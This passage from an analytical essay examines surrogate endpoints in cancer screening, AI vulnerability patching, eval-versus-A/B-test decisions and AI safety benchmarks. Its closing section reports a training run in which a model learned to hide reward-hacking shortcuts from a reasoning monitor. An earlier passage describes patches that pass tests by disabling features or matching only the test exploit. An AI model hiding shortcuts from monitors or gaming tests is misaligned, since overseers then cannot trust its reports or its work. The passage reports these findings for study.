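Faecal leakage affected 6% of men in both the surgery group and the monitoring group, so only radiotherapy seems to have increased it. Because the men were randomly assigned to treatments, the differences between columns estimate the effects of treatment. At seven years, surgery had raised the rate of urine leakage by about eight percentage points and the rate of lost erections by about 12. These figures probably understate the effect of surgery, since 46% of the monitored men had had surgery or radiotherapy by then. By year 12, sexual function was about equally poor in all three groups, partly because the men had aged.

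The UK National Screening Committee modelled the effect of screening 1,000 men aged 50 to 60 with the PSA test and modern MRI scans. Doctors would diagnose 28 of them. Screening would save up to two lives and overdiagnose up to 20 men, 12 of whom would have treatment they didn't need. If all 12 had surgery, the ProtecT differences imply that after seven years about one more of them would be wearing pads and one or two more would be without erections. Men would differ on whether to accept that risk for the chance of being one of the two saved.

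Several experts quoted by the Science Media Centre expect less harm today because doctors monitor more low-risk tumours and have better surgical methods. Monitoring should help, although the committee's model assumes that 61% of men with the lowest-grade tumours will switch to surgery or radiotherapy within 15 years. The evidence on newer methods is less encouraging. Donovan and colleagues cite studies of treatments given since 2010, including robot-assisted surgery, that found similar side effects over the first three to five years.

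In May 2026 the committee recommended screening only a small high-risk group, according to Cancer Research UK's *UK NSC recommends prostate cancer screening for men with a BRCA2 gene* (2026). These are men with a family history of cancer and a change in BRCA2, a gene linked to fast-growing prostate tumours. A larger share of the tumours found in these men should be dangerous, so treating them should bring more benefit for the same side effects.

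### Patches that don't fix the flaw

A patch can also do harm by breaking a feature, opening a new hole, or leaving the old one open while everybody believes it is closed. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password-manager company 1Password tested how often this happens when a language model writes the patch. They chose six serious vulnerabilities in open-source software, including Chrome and the Linux kernel. All six were too recent for the models to have learned the fixes in training, and each official fix involved several files, functions or routes through the code.

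ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each made 540 attempts at each vulnerability, under nine different sets of instructions. A patch succeeded only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and didn't wrongly change how the program behaved. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the results for 6,080 patches, after excluding 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked up the official fix:

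| Result | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw with no unwanted changes | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but changed unrelated behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw open, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

Some of the instructions contained deliberate mistakes. The success rate was 15% when the instructions misdescribed the cause of the flaw or how to fix it, and only 31% when they were carefully checked and correct. More than a third of the patches that fixed the flaw were fragile. They blocked the route to the dangerous code instead of removing the code, so an attacker might find another route.

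Six vulnerabilities are a very small sample, however many patches the models write for each. If a model always fixed two of the six and never fixed the other four, it would score 33%, and replacing one vulnerability could move that score by 17 points. 1Password says that success rates varied considerably between the six. The researchers also deliberately picked complicated flaws, so the results don't apply to simple ones. The two models graded the patches, including their own, although the researchers reviewed cases where the models disagreed.

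Other evidence is more favourable to AI patches. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that maintainers had already merged 37 contributions from a project in which the security firm uses AI to help open-source developers. Some of these were tests or tools rather than fixes. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI vulnerability research, describes a restricted-access system called the Defense Factory and reports that developers rarely had to roll back its approved fixes. But a low rollback rate can miss incomplete fixes, because developers roll back a patch when it breaks something, and an incomplete fix may not break anything.

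The most direct reply to 1Password is a reanalysis by Naik (2026) on the Trail of Bits blog. Wheeler, in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide for developers, summarises Naik's objections: some instructions required the models to apply the wrong fix or forbade testing, and the models ran only at their default reasoning settings. Naik found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the exploit that came with the task. Trail of Bits has a stake in the dispute, because the 1Password paper criticises two patches from Patch the Planet. 1Password has since conceded that its constraints may have held the models back.

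The 86% and the 26% can both be right, because blocking one exploit is much easier than closing every route to a flaw. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) warns that a patch can pass a single-exploit test by switching off the affected feature or by recognising only the malicious input used in the test. It says a patch that blocks the test exploit but breaks part of a feature is worse than no patch, because it gives false assurance. This seems too strong as a general rule, since blocking the exploit protects people for a while if attackers are using only that one. However, developers who think the flaw is fixed won't return to complete the repair.

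*CVE Bench* (giovannigatti, 2026), a smaller test, gives a result between the two. The best of the five models tested fixed half of the 20 real vulnerabilities. The first published scores were three to seven points too low because some tests rejected valid fixes, so automatic grading can also underrate a model.

All these figures may soon be out of date. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* points out that 1Password didn't test newer models such as Anthropic's Mythos. The effort of checking patches is likely to remain a problem for longer. An attempt cost between two and three dollars, but Mierczuk and colleagues argue that a reviewer who understands the code well enough to judge a patch could often have written a good one. Google's *From finding to fixing reducing maintainer burden with automated patches*, which promotes the company's own patching agent, acknowledges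 that many AI patches have had "net-negative value" once people count the time spent on triage and review.

### Publishing a flaw also informs attackers

Publishing a software flaw can increase the danger to everyone who hasn't installed the fix, because attackers also read the announcement. This differs from diagnosing a person's cancer, which doesn't give anyone else the disease.

Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, describes how quickly attacks can follow the publication of security flaws. OpenEMR is a free medical records program used by an estimated 100,000 healthcare providers. In November 2026, more than 100 CVEs for it became public, many of them issued by VulnCheck, where Baines works. VulnCheck issued its first batch on 8 November and set up decoy servers running vulnerable copies of the program. The first attacks arrived the next day. By 27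 November, the decoys had recorded 1,053 attacks from 12 internet addresses, using six of the new flaws and two from earlier in the year. One attacker stole the database password and planted test files for a hidden control program in under four minutes.

Before this, OpenEMR had more than 200 recorded vulnerabilities over a decade, apparently without any public report of an attack that used one, according to SecurityWeek. The timing suggests that publication prompted the attacks. But VulnCheck set up these decoys only after publishing the flaws, so they couldn't have recorded earlier attacks. The decoys also measure attempted attacks on fake clinics, not harm to patients. Attackers used only about one in 20 of the new flaws.

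Whether publication does more good than harm depends largely on how many people install the fix. As a simplification, suppose that nobody would be protected without the announcement, that a share u of users install the fix before any attack, and that publicity multiplies the risk to everybody else by m. Publishing then reduces the total number of attacks if

(1 − u) × m < 1

If 90% of users install the fix in time, publishing reduces attacks as long as it raises the risk to the other users less than tenfold. If only 26% do, publishing increases attacks once it raises that risk by more than about 35%. The lower figure is plausible. Sultan (2026), in *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated*, reports that Verizon found that only 26% of cases were fully fixed among flaws that attackers were already known to use.

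This calculation makes publication look worse than it is, because attackers may already know about the flaw or may soon find it with the same AI tools. They can also work out the flaw from the fix. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview 18 recent security patches for the Firefox browser, and it built working attacks from eight of them without help. It did the same for eight of 21 Windows patches, even though the source code wasn't available. If a company releases a fix without explaining it, a capable attacker can still work out what changed, while users have less reason to install it quickly. There is therefore a good case for publishing the flaw once a fix is ready, but a much weaker one before then, when most users can only respond by turning the program off.

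### When there are too many findings to sort

Acting on some findings can also delay action on others. For example, a team that can deal with ten reports a day and receives eight, one of which is usually serious, deals with them all on the day they arrive. Suppose an AI tool increases this to 20 reports a day, including two serious ones. If the team works through them in order of arrival, the backlog grows by ten a day, and a serious flaw reported after a month waits another month behind 300 other reports. If the team could recognise the serious reports at a glance, it would fix both on the day they arrived, and the tool would have helped.

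Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, models this loss of sorting ability. The load on a team is the number of actionable findings that arrive divided by the number it can triage, meaning check and put in order of priority. When the load is 1 or less, the quality of triage is 1. Above that it falls:

triage quality = 1 / (1 + γ × (load − 1))

γ sets how much quality falls when the team is overloaded. If γ is 1 and three times as many findings arrive as the team can handle, quality falls to one third. The model divides each flaw's contribution to risk by this quality, so the same unfixed flaw counts three times as much. That contribution also grows with the time between the first reliable attack and the fix, which a growing backlog lengthens.

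Faghani ran the model on simulated networks of 260 connected computer systems, with AI speeding up discovery by up to ten times. More discovery led to larger backlogs and more systems under attackers' control. The direction of this result was almost inevitable because the equations assume that overload makes triage worse. Faghani states that the data are synthetic and that the simulation doesn't measure real break-ins.

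The simulation is more useful for comparing remedies, but the paper's account of them is inconsistent. According to the abstract, separating systems from each other can reduce the spread of an attack more than faster repair does in networks with a few heavily connected hubs. In the reported results for such a network, however, faster repair worked much better. Doubling repair capacity lowered the risk score to 0.66, while separation left it at 0.83. Doing both gave 0.62.

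The model may also understate the overload, because it counts only actionable findings, and people have to read the others before dismissing them. Only five of the 45 reports in curl's batch described vulnerabilities, so the team read nine reports for each vulnerability. Severity labels only partly solve this problem. When Claude rated more than 90% of its findings high or critical, the labels did little to help maintainers decide what to fix first.

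### Weighing the benefit against the cost

Medical statisticians have a standard way to put correct flags and unnecessary actions on one scale. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced it in 2006 as part of decision curve analysis. For a test given to n people, it is

net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × p / (1 − p)

The threshold probability, p, is the chance of disease at which a person would be equally willing to act or to wait. Someone who would accept at most nine unnecessary biopsies to find one dangerous cancer has a threshold of 10%, so each unnecessary biopsy counts as one ninth of a cancer found. If a test sends 100 of 1,000 men for a biopsy and 30 have a dangerous cancer, the net benefit is 30/1,000 − 70/1,000 × 1/9, or about 0.022. That is as good as finding 22 dangerous cancers among the 1,000 men with no unnecessary biopsies. People disagree about p, so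 researchers plot the net benefit for a range of values in a decision curve.

This measures prevented harm only if a true positive means a case where acting helps, not just a confirmed finding. In the earlier example, a finder gets 100 flaws fixed at year 0.5 instead of year 3, and attackers exploit unfixed flaws at a rate of 1% a year, so the finder averts 2.46 exploitations. Suppose each exploitation would have done 1,000 units of harm, where a unit might be an hour of skilled work. Triaging and fixing a finding takes 10 units, and each fix has a 5% chance of causing a regression (breaking something that used to work), which does 100 units of harm.

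- Harm averted: 2.46 × 1,000 = 2,460
- Triage and repair: 100 × 10 = 1,000
- Regressions: 100 × 5% × 100 = 500
- Balance: 2,460 − 1,000 − 500 = +960

Acting on a finding costs 15 units on average, so the work is worthwhile if more than 1.5% of the fixes avert an exploitation. With this 1.5% as the threshold probability, 2.46 true positives and 97.54 unnecessary fixes, the formula gives the same balance of +960. Counting all 100 confirmed flaws as true positives would give +98,500, about a hundred times too much.

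The numbers are invented, but they show how easily the balance can change sign. Each row below changes one thing in the example:

| Change | Exploitations averted, net | Balance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.46 | +960 |
| Attackers exploit flaws at half the rate | 1.24 | −260 |
| A backlog delays every fix by a year | 1.47 | −30 |
| Publishing the flaws leads to one extra exploitation | 1.46 | −40 |
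| Only 46% of the patches work | 1.13 | −370 |
| Attackers exploit flaws at 20 times the rate | 35.6 | +34,100 |

The 46% is the share of patches in the 1Password study that fixed the flaw without adding another, so it represents unreviewed patches for difficult flaws. In the last row, attackers are so active that the drawbacks of the repairs hardly matter. A finder could therefore be worth running on a popular web browser but a waste of effort on a program that nobody attacks, even if it were equally accurate on both.

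Even when acting on findings does more good than harm, the people who do the work may not be the ones who benefit. The maintainers of a free program may do all 1,500 units of work, while the companies that use it avoid the break-ins. This helps explain why curl's maintainers would close their reporting channels for a month even if the reports were worth acting on overall.

Better triage can raise the balance even if no new flaws are found. If reading a report takes two of the ten units, and reviewers can pick out 50 of the 100 flaws that nobody would ever exploit, leaving those 50 unfixed saves 650 units and raises the balance from +960 to +1,610. But the reviewers have to be very accurate, because if fixing just one of the 50 would have prevented an exploitation, leaving it unfixed loses 1,000 units, more than the triage saved.

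## Surrogate endpoints: when another measure can stand in for the outcome

Finding out whether a detector does more good than harm requires measuring the outcome, which is slow. *Considerations for using potential surrogate endpoints in cancer screening trials* (Webb, Berg and colleagues, 2024) puts the length of a screening trial at 5 to 15 years, with thousands of participants. Researchers therefore look for a surrogate endpoint that is quicker or cheaper to observe. In cancer screening, the leading candidate is the number of people diagnosed at an advanced stage. For AI systems, the surrogate is usually a benchmark score.

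Using a surrogate can also make a trial more likely to detect a benefit with the same number of people. Sasieni, Brentnall and Duffy (2026), in *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint*, simulated screening trials of the usual sizes in which screening saved lives. The trials detected the benefit 76% of the time when they counted advanced cancers and 37% of the time when they counted deaths. However, a surrogate is useful only if it leads to the same decision as the outcome would have, and some have led doctors to make seriously wrong decisions.

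### The surrogate paradox

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats, and those who have a lot of them are more likely to die. In the 1980s, doctors often prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats, assuming that this would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide. The researchers first checked that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned the patient to the drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

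This is the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. It can happen because a treatment may have several effects. If suppressing the extra beats had saved 10 patients in every 1,000, the drugs' other effects on the heart would have had to kill about 58 to produce the net result of about 48 more deaths. Or the extra beats may only have been a sign of a damaged heart, in which case suppressing them saved nobody.

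A security team could run into the same paradox if it installed AI-written patches for known vulnerabilities and some of the patches introduced new ones that nobody had counted. The team's count of unfixed vulnerabilities would fall while the risk of a break-in rose.

In *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data*, Dean, Neufeld and colleagues (2026) bring up the heart drugs because researchers have started to use AI predictions as surrogate endpoints. For example, a model could estimate a patient's risk of heart failure from a recording of the heart's electrical activity, once before treatment and once after. A trial could then report the change in predicted risk without waiting for patients to develop heart failure. American regulators have already approved an AI tool that supplies an endpoint for trials of liver disease.

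Dean and colleagues explain that accurate predictions aren't enough, because the model learned from untreated patients. It can identify recordings that usually come before heart failure, but it can't show whether a new drug changes the disease or only the recording. They are less worried about tools that automate a measurement people already make, such as reading a biopsy, although the biopsy result may itself be a surrogate.

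### Prentice's criteria

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict definition. A measure is a surrogate if a treatment affects the outcome if and only if it affects the measure. Write T for whether a person had the treatment, S for the surrogate and Y for the outcome. Prentice's criteria are then:

| Criterion | In symbols |
|---|---|
| The treatment changes the surrogate | P(S given T) ≠ P(S) |
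| The treatment changes the outcome | P(Y given T) ≠ P(Y) |
| The surrogate predicts the outcome | P(Y given S) ≠ P(Y) |
| Once we know the surrogate, the treatment tells us nothing more about the outcome | P(Y given S and T) = P(Y given S) |

The last criterion, that the treatment's whole effect on the outcome must pass through the surrogate, is the hardest to meet. The heart drugs failed it, because patients with few extra heartbeats were more likely to die if a drug had lowered the number.

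Cancer stage can also fail as a surrogate. If stage were a perfect surrogate, a patient with an early-stage tumour would have the same chance of dying whether a scan or a symptom had led to the diagnosis. But because of length bias and overdiagnosis, early-stage patients in a screened group may do better than those in an unscreened group even if screening has helped none of them. Webb and colleagues consider it essentially impossible to verify that a treatment acts only through the surrogate.

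### Surrogacy across trials

Prentice's criteria concern the people within one trial. Someone who has to decide about a new treatment needs to know something else, which is whether treatments that improve the surrogate also tend to improve the outcome. This property is called trial-level surrogacy. To measure it, researchers take many trials, calculate the effect on the surrogate and the effect on the outcome in each, and see how closely the two go together:

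trial-level R² = (correlation between true effects on the surrogate and true effects on the outcome)²

R² measures how well a linear function of the effect on the surrogate predicts the effect on the outcome, on a scale from 0 (no help) to 1 (exact prediction).

Either kind of surrogacy can hold without the other. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, proves this with two small constructions. This table shows the first, in which positive numbers are improvements:

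| Trial | Effect on the surrogate | Change in outcome per unit of surrogate | Effect on the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| B | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| C | +2 | +0.5 | +1 |
| D | +2 | −0.5 | −1 |

In each trial, the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate, so Prentice's criteria hold. But if a fifth treatment improved the surrogate by 2, we could not tell whether it helped or harmed people, because the link between surrogate and outcome differs from trial to trial.

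In the second construction, every treatment improves the surrogate and the outcome by the same amount, but through separate mechanisms. For example, each security course might reduce the share of staff who fall for a test phishing email and the share who fall for a real one by equal amounts. A course's effect on the test then perfectly predicts its effect on real attacks. Prentice's last criterion still fails, because an employee's test result is partly luck, and knowing whether they took the course would improve our prediction of whether they fall for a real attack.

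Trial-level surrogacy is difficult to measure. Three recent reviews correlated the effects of screening on advanced cancer with its effects on deaths and reached very different conclusions. Sasieni and colleagues used their simulation to test what such a correlation can show. In one version, advanced stage was a valid surrogate, and all the benefit of screening came from finding cancers earlier. In another, it was invalid because screening moved cancers to an earlier stage but the patients still died.

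| Simulated cancer | Correlation with a valid surrogate | Correlation with an invalid surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Lung | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Liver | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Prostate, short follow-up | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| All cancers together | 0.61 | 0.41 |

The useless surrogate for lung cancer has a higher correlation with deaths than the perfect one for prostate cancer. Deaths are few and each trial's estimate is noisy, so the correlation can be weak even when a surrogate is valid. Chance can also produce a strong correlation for an invalid surrogate. If a trial's control group happens to include more people with aggressive tumours, the screened group will have fewer advanced cancers and fewer deaths, even though screening did nothing.

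The line fitted through the points was more informative than the correlation. When the surrogate was valid, the line predicted fewer deaths for a 15% fall in advanced cancers, with a margin of error that usually excluded zero effect. When the surrogate was invalid, the margin of error included zero effect.

A surrogate that predicted the outcome perfectly in past trials might still fail in the next one. Sasieni and colleagues imagine a set of trials that differ only in how many people attend screening. Deaths fall in proportion to attendance, so attendance looks like an excellent surrogate. Then a new trial has very high attendance, but the hospitals can't cope with the positive results, so nobody is diagnosed before symptoms appear and no lives are saved.

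They would rather test the links between stage and death directly. For instance, researchers can ask whether patients with early tumours survive much better, whether most deaths come from tumours found late, and whether the tumours a test can detect are deadlier than others at the same stage. Sasieni has a stake in the answer because he is the first author of the main results of the NHS-Galleri trial, which used advanced stage as its primary endpoint.

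### Fewer stage IV cancers, but as many deaths

The UK Collaborative Trial of Ovarian Cancer Screening (UKCTOCS) followed about 200,000 women for a median of 16 years. One group had a yearly blood test, followed by an ultrasound scan if the result was worrying. Stage IV cancer, the most advanced kind, was about a quarter less common in this group than in the unscreened group, but about 0.6% of the women in each group died of ovarian cancer.

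Sasieni and colleagues dispute the common view that this proves advanced stage is a poor surrogate. The stage IV result came from an unplanned analysis, and in their simulations of ovarian cancer a trial could easily show a real effect on stage and miss a real effect on deaths. These objections are fair, but they leave open whether the women benefited. A country that had introduced national screening because of the stage IV figures would still have no evidence, 16 years later, that it saved lives.

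### Counting late cancers without being misled

Researchers can report late cancers as a share of diagnosed cancers or as a number among everyone randomised. In this example, two tests are each offered to 10,000 people. Test A finds only extra harmless tumours, while Test B finds 15 dangerous tumours before they reach a late stage.

| | No screening | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early cancers that would have caused symptoms | 50 | 50 | 65 |
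| Overdiagnosed cancers, all early | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Late cancers | 50 | 50 | 35 |
| Share of cancers found late | 50% | 33% | 35% |
| Late cancers per 10,000 people | 50 | 50 | 35 |

The useless test looks slightly better than the useful one when they are compared by the share of cancers found late. Overdiagnosis adds early cancers to the denominator, so the share falls even though just as many people have late cancer. The number of late cancers per person randomised has a fixed denominator, and it shows that only Test B helped.

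Webb and colleagues describe two trials of chest x-rays in which the share of lung cancers too advanced for surgery fell, but the number of these advanced cancers didn't. They also advise against using a rise in early-stage cancers as an endpoint, because it can occur without a fall in the number of advanced ones.

The better measure can still be wrong if finding a tumour earlier doesn't change how it behaves. Webb and colleagues raise this possibility for blood tests that look for tumour DNA. A small tumour that already sheds enough DNA to detect may be more advanced than it looks, so the patient might die of it anyway.

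### NHS-Galleri

Cirillo criticised NHS-Galleri, the large English trial of a blood test for many cancers, for counting detections as success. Its primary endpoint, the number of stage III and IV cancers in each group, was a better measure than detections. About 142,000 volunteers aged 50 to 77 gave blood up to three times, a year apart. The researchers tested samples from half of the volunteers and stored those from the other half. Levin-Scherz (2026) reports in *Grail multicancer early detection test did not significantly reduce Stage III* that the researchers hoped to see 20% fewer late-stage cancers in the tested group.

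The table combines results from Sasieni, Johnson and colleagues' *Effect of Screening with Multicancer Early-Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) with figures from NHS-Galleri's *Did the test help find cancer early?* and The ASCO Post's *Annual Galleri Screening Reduced Stage IV Cancer Diagnoses but Missed Primary Endpoint*. The first three rows cover 12 types of cancer that are often diagnosed late, and the last two cover all types.

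| Measure | Tested group compared with control group |
|---|---|
| Stage III and IV cancers | 3% more (plausible range: 8% fewer to 14% more) |
| Stage IV cancers | 14% fewer (plausible range: 26% fewer to no change) |
| Stage I and II cancers | 16% more |
| Cancers found by any screening | 1,173 against 290 |
| All cancers diagnosed | 3,637 against 3,400 |

In an NHS trial of a cancer blood test, screening did not reduce late-stage cancers. The test would look very successful if judged by the number of cancers found, because screening found four times as many. Gibbs (2026), in *First papers published from major NHS cancer blood test trial*, reports that about half the people with a positive result had cancer, and that fewer than 0.5% of people without cancer tested positive. But only about a third of people with cancer tested positive.

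The fall in stage IV cancers is harder to interpret. It grew with each round of testing, from 9% to 22% to 26%, as one would expect if the test worked. Charles Swanton, one of the trial's leaders, calls it clinically meaningful because the outlook for stage IV is much worse than for cancers caught earlier. The tested group also had more stage III cancers, especially in the first round. Some of these may be tumours that would otherwise have reached stage IV, and those patients may well live longer. Others may be existing stage III tumours that the first test found sooner. Some tumours may also have been diagnosed at stage III instead of stage IV but will still kill the patient at the same age.

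The 237 extra cancers in the tested group may reflect overdiagnosis, but lead time could also explain them. With these extra cancers, judging the trial by the share of cancers found late could have made it look misleadingly successful. If both groups had the same number of late cancers, a 7% increase in all cancers would by itself have lowered that share by about 6.5%.

A result about cancer stage can't show how many lives the test saves. *Clinical Significance of a Multicancer Screening Trial With Stage-Based End Points*, a modelling study that predates the results, estimated that three rounds of screening would reduce late cancers by 6% to 23% and cancer deaths over five years by 6% to 9%. The trial's result for late cancers is consistent with only the low end of that forecast. The researchers will reanalyse the stages with another year of data and look at deaths in a few years, but Levin-Scherz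 notes that the trial was too small to detect a difference in deaths.

People have drawn different conclusions from the same figures. An editorial published with the results gave an "unambiguous 'no'" on whether the test was ready for population-wide screening. An FDA advisory committee backed the test despite open questions, according to Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *FDA-Beratungsgremium unterstützt Galleri-Bluttest zur Krebsfrüherkennung trotz offener Fragen* (2026). McGill Office for Science and Society's *This Blood Test Screens for Cancer. Should You Vote for It?* reports that the committee was split and that one member changed their vote twice.

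### AI that finds more polyps

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for and removes polyps, small growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI systems can now watch the video and mark possible polyps on the screen. The usual surrogate is the share of patients in whom the doctor finds an adenoma, the kind of polyp most likely to become cancerous. This choice is reasonable because patients of doctors who find more adenomas are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

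In one of the first randomised trials, Pu Wang and colleagues tested such a system on 1,058 patients in China. Doctors found adenomas in 29% of patients with the system and 20% without it. Most of the extra adenomas were tiny. They found 185 adenomas of the smallest size with the system and 102 without it. They also found more of the larger ones, 77 compared with 58, but that difference could be due to chance.

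Few tiny adenomas ever become cancer, so the benefit of removing more of them is probably small. A careful doctor who finds more adenomas may also be better at finding the dangerous ones, but using an AI system to find more may not bring the same improvement. In 2025 a panel writing in the BMJ made a weak recommendation against using these systems routinely, meaning that many well-informed patients could reasonably choose otherwise. The panel expected the systems to have little effect on cancer and to lead to more follow-up colonoscopies.

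### Replacing live tests with benchmark scores

Software companies face the same choice whenever they change an AI product. They can run an A/B test, which gives a random half of users the new version and compares the two groups' outcomes, or an offline evaluation, which scores the new version on a fixed set of tasks and takes much less time. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, asks when a company can safely launch a change based on the offline score alone. He treats each past change as a trial, with one effect on the score and one on the users.

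His running example is a customer support chatbot. The offline score is the share of replies that another model judges correct, and the outcome is the share of customers whose problem is solved without a human and who don't return within a week. The company has records of 200 past changes. The true R² between the two effects is 0.6, but noise hides much of the relationship:

observed R² = true R² × reliability of the score effects × reliability of the outcome effects

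Reliability is the share of the variation between measured effects that is real. In the example, real differences in the score have a variance of 4 and noise adds 1, so the score's reliability is 4/5 = 0.8. For the outcome, the real variance and the noise variance are both 0.09, so its reliability is 0.5. The company would therefore see an R² of 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24 and might wrongly give up on its evaluation.

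Schultzberg corrects for the noise by estimating it and subtracting it, which works less well when the noise is large. In his simulations with a true R² of 0.5 and noise twice as large as the real variation, the corrected estimate was typically off by about 0.28. Safety classifiers would probably be a harder case than support chatbots, because injuries are much rarer than unsolved problems. If the reliability of the outcome were 0.1, a true R² of 0.6 would appear as 0.05.

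Once the company knows the relationship, it can set a rule for which changes need an A/B test. To keep the risk of launching a useless or harmful change at 10% or less, it launches a change without a test if the score rises by at least 2.94 percentage points, and drops it if the score falls by at least 3.02. It tests everything in between. Even with an R² of 0.6, about 80% of changes still need a test.

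Two mistakes could make the rule unsafe. The first is using a judge that treats the old and new versions differently. In one example, a change improves the true quality of replies by two points, but the judging model is three points less likely to rate a good reply as good when it is written in the new version's style. The score then falls by a quarter of a point, and adding more tasks only makes the company more confident that the change made replies worse.

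The other is to mix different kinds of change. Suppose one group of changes worsens both the score and the outcome, and another group improves both. Across the two groups, the score and the outcome rise together, even if the score doesn't predict the outcome within either group. In Schultzberg's example, two groups that each have an R² of 0 have an R² of 0.81 when combined. Comparisons between very different AI models have this weakness. A benchmark may correctly rank a model from 2023 below one from 2026 but not help in choosing between two versions of the same classifier.

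Schultzberg also tried the method on real data from Upworthy, a website that randomly showed readers different headlines for the same article. A language model rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get, and the outcome was how many people clicked. Across 183 headline changes, the corrected R² was only 0.023. The rule would have required an improvement of 134 points on a 100-point scale, so every change would have gone to an A/B test.

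This wasn't a fair test of offline evaluation in general, because Schultzberg knowingly chose a mismatched measure, and a headline can be clear without being tempting. But the ratings were 93% reliable, so the result does show that a precise measure can be a useless surrogate.

### Why the company has to keep checking

A surrogate may stop working over time. Once the company launches high-scoring changes without A/B tests, it no longer learns what those changes do to users. If developers find ways to raise the score without helping anyone, the remaining A/B tests may look normal, because they cover only changes with middling scores.

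In Schultzberg's simulation, after the relationship between the surrogate and the outcome broke down, 31% of the changes launched without a test failed to help users or harmed them, although the rule was supposed to keep that share to at most 10%. When the company monitored only the remaining A/B tests, it caught the problem in only 1.7% of runs. When it also ran A/B tests on a random 40% of the changes it would otherwise have launched without one, it caught the problem in 96% of runs, typically within three or four rounds of launches.

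Such audits are easier to run than they might seem, because the company can launch the change and keep a small share of users on the old version for comparison. With a safety classifier, though, an audit might give some users weaker protection, which is harder to justify than showing them a worse headline.

### Chains of proxies in safety benchmarks

Unlike the company in Schultzberg's examples, developers of AI safety benchmarks usually can't measure the outcome. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 of these benchmarks and describe many of the measures as proxies for proxies. A benchmark designer starts with an idea such as "toxicity", writes prompts to represent it, and uses software to turn the answers into a number. Each step can weaken the connection with harm. If a model's toxicity score falls from 0.48 to 0.23, nobody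 knows whether users suffer half as much harm, because nobody has compared the scale with actual harm to users.

The review found that 79% of the 210 benchmarks rely mainly on pass or fail rates and 68% use single exchanges instead of longer conversations. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harm, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for where they set the boundaries.

Yu and colleagues suggest a first step towards a better measure, which is to multiply the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use. The table applies their formula to their figures for Claude 3 Haiku, an old model. (For the last two rows, the results printed in the paper don't match the formula, so these are recalculated.)

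| Type of request | Refused | Requests per million | Not refused, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 500 | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 1,400 | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 7,900 | 1,530 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 59,300 | 9,010 |

The refusal rates range from 81% to 98%, but the number of answered requests varies by a factor of about 800. That number still measures exposure rather than harm. One bad answer to a suicidal user may matter more than all 9,010 answers about sex, and we can't determine from a benchmark whether it does.

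### From benchmark scores to people

Some randomised trials have compared a model's score with the results people get when they use it. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) analyses one such trial, by Bean and colleagues. Language models identified the medical condition 95% of the time when given a complete description of a patient written by doctors. Members of the public who used the models to work out what was wrong in such cases were right only 34% of the time, no better than people without a model.

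Raman and colleagues divide the 61-point gap into steps:

| Test conditions | Correct |
|---|---|
| Doctors write the question | 95% |
| Patients write the question | 83% |
| Patients have a conversation with the model | 64% |
| Patients reach their own conclusion | 34% |

A benchmark that used real patients' questions and longer conversations could reproduce the first two drops, but not the last one, of 30 points, which depends on what people do with the answer. The size of each drop depends partly on the order of the steps, and newer models may be better at drawing out what a patient has forgotten to mention.

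Another trial addresses developers' serious concern that AI could help untrained people do dangerous biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports on 153 novices who attempted a series of laboratory tasks, randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. The models of the time scored well on biology benchmarks, yet 5.2% of the novices with models completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

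So few people finished that the trial could have missed a real benefit. The group with models did better on most of the individual tasks, including growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%, though chance could also explain those differences. The models are also now more than a year old. But the trial shows that benchmark scores can be a poor guide to what novices achieve in a laboratory. A classifier that blocks answers to benchmark questions may therefore prevent less harm than the scores suggest, at least when the users are novices like these.

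### Training on the surrogate

Unlike a tumour, an AI system can be trained to do better on almost any measure, and this can destroy the measure's connection with the outcome. Google described an example in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). Its models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read this text to see whether a model is taking a shortcut, such as passing a test without doing the task. During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well.

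Openly discussed shortcuts then fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A monitor that read the reasoning would still have reported a large improvement.

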